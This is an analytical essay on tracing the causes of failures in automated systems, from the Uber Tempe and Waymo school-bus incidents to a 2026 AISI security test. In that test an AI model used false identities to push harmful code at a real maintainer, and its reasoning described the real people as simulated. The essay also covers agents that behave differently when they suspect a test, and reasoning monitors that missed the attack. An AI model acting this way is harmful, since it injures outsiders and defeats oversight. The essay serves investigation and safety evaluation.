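Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognized the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. But Uber had also changed the path prediction and emergency braking, so the simulation supports the repairs as a whole without showing which were needed.

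No published test isolates the effect of the classification. The software might have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently recognized her as a pedestrian, but this is conjecture, as is the effect of keeping her past positions. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the class had stayed the same just long enough for the code to use a few tenths of a second of history. It still predicted that she would continue along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. A longer history might have revealed that she was moving sideways, or the wrong class might have outweighed it.

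Removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little, even though the delay seems the most obvious fault. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had already calculated that it could not avoid the crash within its braking limits. Without the delay, it would only have sounded the alert and begun its gradual slowdown a second earlier. The operator looked up about a second before impact anyway, and managed only to turn the wheel at the last moment.

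The recorded speeds allow a rough calculation of what other changes would have done. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began.

| Change to the code | Approximate impact speed |
|---|---|
| None | 39 mph |
| No delay, and braking allowed even if it can't prevent the crash | 30 to 35 mph |
| The same, and braking force allowed to build up as fast as in Uber's later software | 20 to 25 mph |

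The second row is disappointing because the original software increased the braking force so slowly that the car would have reached her before braking at full strength. An engineer who tested these rules one at a time would underestimate the effect of each.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against their complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

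The classifier and the tracking rule do not appear in that statement. The NTSB treated them as limitations that were to be expected in a system under development and that Uber should have guarded against. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks.

Investigators based their finding on safety culture on specific decisions by Uber's test division. The division had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it went from two operators per car to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the video, even though its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the crash.

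Arizona prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person nearest an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, even if that person had little real control, and this protects the system and its makers.

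Much of the NTSB's evidence supports this view. People are very poor at monitoring automation, and they get worse as failures become rarer. This operator had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Uber designed the system to suppress braking without warning her, and it alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact.

But the operator's failure was more than a lapse of attention. Her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip, against company policy, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down. On the earlier lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no interaction. She had trained for people stepping into the road, and watching for them was her main job.

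Elish's argument is more convincing as an objection to blaming only the operator than as a reason to excuse her. If either an attentive operator or a working emergency brake would have prevented the crash, both failures can have a degree of responsibility of 1, the maximum on Chockler and Halpern's scale, and convicting the operator does not reduce the company's responsibility. Trying only one defendant may still give the public the impression that it does.

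### A school bus in Austin

In driverless taxis, the person nearest the automation may be in another state. On 12 January 2026, a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, illegally passed a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB, the events went as follows:

1. The car stopped for the bus. Video shows that it was the first vehicle to do so, as Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports.
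2. It sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another vehicle passed the bus.
4. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The car drove on past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed. The video and the record of the exchange show that the car stopped correctly, the agent gave a wrong answer, and the car moved off after receiving it.

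They don't separate perception from planning. The software may have been unable to tell whether the signals were active, or it may have recognized them but followed a rule that required confirmation before the car could continue. If the car's cameras had clearly picked up the stop arms, it is also unclear why the planning code let one word from an agent override that detection. Investigators would need the detector's outputs and the planner's rules to settle this. To judge the agent fairly, they would also need the images on the agent's screen and when they arrived.

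School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) attributed the incident to human error in March, when the NTSB had released only preliminary findings. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The wrong remote answer was a human error, and a correct one would probably have kept the car where it was. But relying on a single remote answer is also a weakness in the system, as relying on a single operator was in Uber's.

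In some earlier incidents, Waymo's cars had also slowed or stopped for a school bus and then continued, but Waymo attributed this partly to a software issue. It updated the software on 17 November 2025, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). To a bystander, the January incident would have looked just like the ones that the update was supposed to prevent, because the wrong answer appears only in the record of the exchange with the agent.

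The incidents continued, and on 9 November 2026 the US car-safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update was adequate and what was causing the violations. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). This could mean the update failed, the software had a second fault, or remote agents caused some of the later incidents. The regulator will have to examine each incident separately, because they may have different causes.

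## What must an overseer have before trusting a verdict?

Waymo could trace the wrong answer in Austin to a remote agent because it had recorded the exchange between the agent and the car. An overseer, such as a regulator, a safety manager or a customer, usually gets a verdict like this from someone else and has to decide whether to act on it. That decision should depend on what evidence the investigators had and how often their method is right.

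### What each record rules out

Each row of this table gives two explanations that an overseer can't tell apart if the item on the left is missing.

| Missing | Explanations that look alike |
|---|---|
| The input to each part | The lens was dirty, or the detector missed a van in a sharp image |
| The outputs passed between parts | The detector missed the van, or the fusion code dropped it |
| The version and settings of every part | An update made the detector worse, or the roads changed |
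| A way to replay the run | The step caused the failure, or it only looks wrong |
| A diagnostician without the suspected fault | The part is healthy, or the diagnostician makes the same mistake |

For an AI agent, the overseer needs the versions of the model, the harness and the serving software. Replay also depends on these versions, because replaying an old run on a newer model tests the newer model, not the one that produced the run.

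The overseer also needs to know that the records cover every relevant run. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

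### Planting faults to test a method

To measure how often a diagnostic method is right, engineers can plant faults, hide their locations from the method, and count its correct answers. They should include runs with no fault to measure false alarms. They should also include runs with two faults, because a method tested only on single faults may always name exactly one part.

*Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind for teams of AI agents. Kong and colleagues started from tasks that a team had solved with randomness switched off as far as possible. They then used a language model to sabotage one or more of the agents by altering what an agent read or replacing its response. In a mathematics task, for example, the model might insert a plausible but wrong calculation. They kept only the runs that then failed, and labelled each with the sabotaged agents and the types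 of error planted. This gave them 9,533 labelled failures from six agent systems, compared with 184 in the hand-labelled Who&When.

The labels record what the researchers planted, which is not always what caused the failure. If they planted two errors and one was enough to ruin the run, the label still lists both. If they altered an agent's instructions and the agent followed them faithfully, the label attributes the failure to the agent, whereas under LongRCA Bench's rules it would be attributed to the instruction. A few runs may also have failed by chance, since hosted models' outputs can vary even with randomness switched off. Engineers could estimate how many by making harmless changes in the same way and counting the failures.

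### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Kong and colleagues argue that their planted errors resemble real ones, because they chose from 14 types of error that other researchers had found in more than 150 real failures. They also report that models trained on the planted errors got better at diagnosing the failures in Who&When, which would be unlikely if the two had nothing in common.

But even if a benchmark's list of error types is realistic, the individual examples may not be, and the types may not be as common as they are in practice. Every run in *Aegis* began as a success, so the benchmark excludes tasks that were too hard for the agents, where many natural failures probably occur. The word-based program also did much better on planted errors than on natural ones, which suggests that planted errors may be recognizable by their wording.

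Planted faults are best for ruling methods out. A method that can't find them is unlikely to find natural ones, but one that can still needs a test on natural failures that people have investigated thoroughly.

### The effect of rare causes

Suppose a detector caused 900 of a manufacturer's 1,000 failures and a sensor caused the other 100. A diagnostic method blames the sensor for 80% of the failures the sensor caused and 10% of those the detector caused.

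| True cause | Method blames sensor | Method blames detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Detector (900) | 90 | 810 |
| All (1,000) | 170 | 830 |

Only 80 of the 170 sensor verdicts (47%) are right, compared with 98% of the detector verdicts. The method is right in 89% of all cases, slightly worse than blaming the detector every time.

On a benchmark with 500 planted faults of each kind, the same method would give 450 sensor verdicts, and 89% of them would be right. An overseer therefore needs the method's two error rates and an estimate of how common each cause is in practice. The share of sensor verdicts that are right is

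s r / ( s r + f (1 − r) )

where r is the share of failures that the sensor causes, s is how often the method recognizes them, and f is how often it wrongly blames the sensor for the others. For 90% of the sensor verdicts to be right in this example, f would have to be about 1%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 300 planted detector faults without a single wrong verdict.

The verdicts can still give a good estimate of the totals. The method attributes 17% of faults to the sensor, and correcting for its error rates gives the true share, (17 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 10%. This works only if the error rates measured on planted faults also hold for natural ones. If f, the rate at which the method wrongly attributes other components' faults to the sensor, were really 15% instead of 10%, the method would attribute 21.5% of faults to the sensor, and the same calculation would give 16%.

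### Should "cannot tell" be an allowed verdict?

In the example, a sensor verdict is right about half the time. If the method returned "cannot tell" instead of those 170 sensor verdicts, 98% of its remaining verdicts would be right, and nobody would replace 90 working sensors.

Events in the summer of 2026 gave a practical argument for allowing a verdict to remain undecided. On 30 July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, and said Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The LessWrong post *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* objected that models can engage in motivated reasoning, so their stated beliefs need more careful treatment. In September, Anthropic withdrew the explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said. The UK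 AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, was more careful about a similar incident on 4 August, saying it was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

However, a "cannot tell" verdict can hide a method's weaknesses. In the example, the method with 98% accuracy would never blame a sensor. A company might also prefer an unclear result, and could get one by keeping poor records. The EU's 2024 product liability directive partly addresses this problem. It covers products, including software, that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and requires courts to presume a product defective if the defendant fails to disclose court-ordered evidence.

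A verdict is useful if it comes with the explanations that have not been ruled out and the test or record that would distinguish between them. Anyone selling a diagnostic method should also publish how often it withholds a verdict for each true cause, which would reveal a method that never attributes a fault to the sensor.

### The security test of July 2026

AISI's incident happened while it was testing whether AI models could break into simulated computer networks. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that models took 19 unauthorized actions on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs, and that Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

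In the most serious run, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. After permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code accepted into an unrelated software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The code was never accepted, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In its reasoning, the model described the real people involved as simulated.

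At least three explanations were possible. The set-up might have led the model to act as it did, the model might have made an honest mistake about who was real, or it might have been willing to harm outsiders to finish its task.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the second explanation for AISI. They stopped the recorded run just before the model submitted the code, and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, with another model simulating its tools.

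Anthropic ran its own replays. The table combines AISI's results with Anthropic's, which come from Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

| Replay starts | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early (Anthropic) | None | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Early (Anthropic) | Model's own reasoning now notes possible harm to real people | Began it in 13% |
| Just before submitting the code (AISI) | All 16 edits | Continued in 25 of 25 |
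| Just before submitting the code (AISI) | All 16 edits and an explicit instruction not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 |
| Middle or late in the attack (Anthropic) | None | Stopped in 2% |
| Middle or late in the attack (Anthropic) | Transcript now shows that the developers are real | Stopped in 5% |

An honest mistake doesn't explain why the model continued. If it had only lacked information about the maintainer, the 16 edits should have stopped it at least sometimes. Anthropic suggests that the model has a kind of momentum and rarely gives up an attack once it has begun. That would also explain why a change early in the run had such a large effect.

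Anthropic's early edit shows that the attack depended on what the model had concluded. It is weaker evidence about the effect of better information, because it put the right conclusion directly into the model's reasoning and so does not show that better information would have led the model to that conclusion.

The replays also tested one possible fault in the harness: the automatic summary in the original run had used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these with neutral words in every replay, and Mythos 5 still continued the attack. The misleading words were therefore not needed to sustain it, although they may have helped to start it.

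### How much did the set-up contribute?

An explicit instruction stopped the attack in 22 of 25 replays, so a clear rule in the original task might have prevented it. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying it had not been clear that such instructions were needed for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them respect such limits anyway.

AISI's 16 edits did not correct the mistake that had put the intended solution off limits. To measure the effect of that mistake, an investigator could correct only that mistake and rerun the task from the beginning many times.

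Järviniemi and colleagues compared eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each starting after several failed attempts at a security task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outside party.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
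| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The same scenarios produced rates from 0% to 60%, so the set-up can't be the whole explanation. But a low rate isn't always a sign of restraint. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 held back, they mostly cited practical obstacles. Opus 4.8 also ran out of context space in 153 of 200 runs, so some of its attacks may have ended early. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may not reflect what it would do on the real internet.

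The most plausible verdict on the July incident is an interaction fault. The task gave the model a reason to look for another route, open internet access made one available, and several other models would probably have stopped instead.

AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer Claude models did better. Anthropic suggests that improved training may be part of the reason. AISI replies that the newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which may have made them behave. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Training and suspicion of being tested both changed between the models, so comparing the attack rates can't separate their effects, and AISI in effect concludes that it cannot tell why the newer models did better.

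### Is a model's stated reason evidence of the cause?

An investigator can read the reasoning that agents often write out as they work, and can also stop a run and ask the model about its situation. Anthropic used both methods in its September study, which included a different incident where Mythos 5 published a harmful software package during a test.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from that run, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated the evidence it received as real for only about 1% of its actions. It could recognize that the evidence was real, but something about the run led it to interpret the same evidence differently.

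Replays then showed that the model's stated belief was a poor guide to why it acted as it did. Stronger evidence that the internet was real, added just before the model committed to the harmful plan, raised the share of replays in which it said the internet was real from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. After reading a single line stating outright that the target was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

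A model's answers also depend on how the investigator asks. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27% when told the answer was a private note. In AISI's replays, six of seven models often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. When the models were asked whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

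Stated reasons are still worth recording. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident at all without the written reasoning. But an investigator should treat a stated reason as a hypothesis, then change what it mentions and see whether the behavior changes.

### Judges that share the fault

Järviniemi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to run their simulations and classify the results, although Opus 5 was also one of the models under test. One of its tasks was to count invalid arguments that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, although many human developers' projects also contain one. Mythos 5 used this argument in 90% of its answers, and Opus 5 often made the same kinds of argument.

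The researchers had listed the 15 invalid arguments in advance, so Opus 5 only had to recognize them, not judge whether they were sound. That makes a shared blind spot less of a problem. Comparisons between conditions are also safer than single rates. If a judge misses a quarter of all attacks, true rates of 80% and 10% are measured as 60% and 7.5%, which is still a large difference.

Using a judge from another company helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

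Errors in the record a diagnostician reads can also lead it to a wrong verdict. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have caught two of its first three incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that saw only the actions would not have seen that reasoning. An overseer could also ask people who have not read the model's reasoning to check a sample of the verdicts.

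### Investigating one's own product

Anthropic has a stake in what investigators conclude about Claude. In July it put most of the blame on the test environment, and it did not correct this until September. But the correction came from Anthropic's own experiments, and in its October study it called the behaviour in AISI's test "a severe form of dishonesty". A developer can investigate itself honestly, and often has records that nobody else can see.

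Outsiders may not be able to tell what such an investigation has left out. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's published safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5, Anthropic found signs that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. Cheema objects that the report gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount the good results.

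AISI had an interest too, because it had designed the test and made the mistake in the instructions. In August it acknowledged that its design choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour. Its October study covered only the model's side, so anyone who read that study alone would get a one-sided account of the cause.

Agreement between AISI and Anthropic is stronger evidence than either verdict alone, because each might have preferred to blame the other. The verdicts aren't fully independent, since the two organizations shared transcripts and discussed their findings during the work. AISI has agreed to give the transcripts to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for a separate review.

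### Records and reports that the law requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. The logs must help to identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act lists what they must contain only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't explicitly require the intermediate outputs or saved states that an investigator needs for replay.

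Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before telling the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause, because a quick repair might destroy evidence.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to document and report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026.

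Cars mostly come under separate rules. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires a recorder that logs when the system was switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or had a severe failure. These records can show whether the driver or the system was in control, but not whether the camera, the detector or the fusion code was at fault. In the United States, the car-safety regulator's crash-reporting order, as amended in June 2025, gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes involving automated driving. Neither rule guarantees investigators a record as detailed as the one the NTSB had for the Tempe crash.

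### Proposals for agent incidents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public incident reports usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning or browsing history. It proposes that developers and the companies using agents keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools, and give these to investigators on request.

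They divide the possible causes into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as a malicious instruction on a web page) and cognitive factors (such as misunderstanding a request). In AISI's incident, the faulty instructions and the open internet were contextual factors, and the model's misreading of the evidence was a cognitive one. Investigators have to infer cognitive factors largely from the model's text output, so verdicts about them need the most testing.

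Overseers can see sensitive records without the records being made public. AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers from each side read the full transcripts, and gave a larger group versions with sensitive details removed.

AISI could not establish whether training had caused the biased reasoning, because it had no access to the training data. In its September study, Anthropic, which did have access, looked for the origin of the same problem. It found examples of biased reasoning in training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause.
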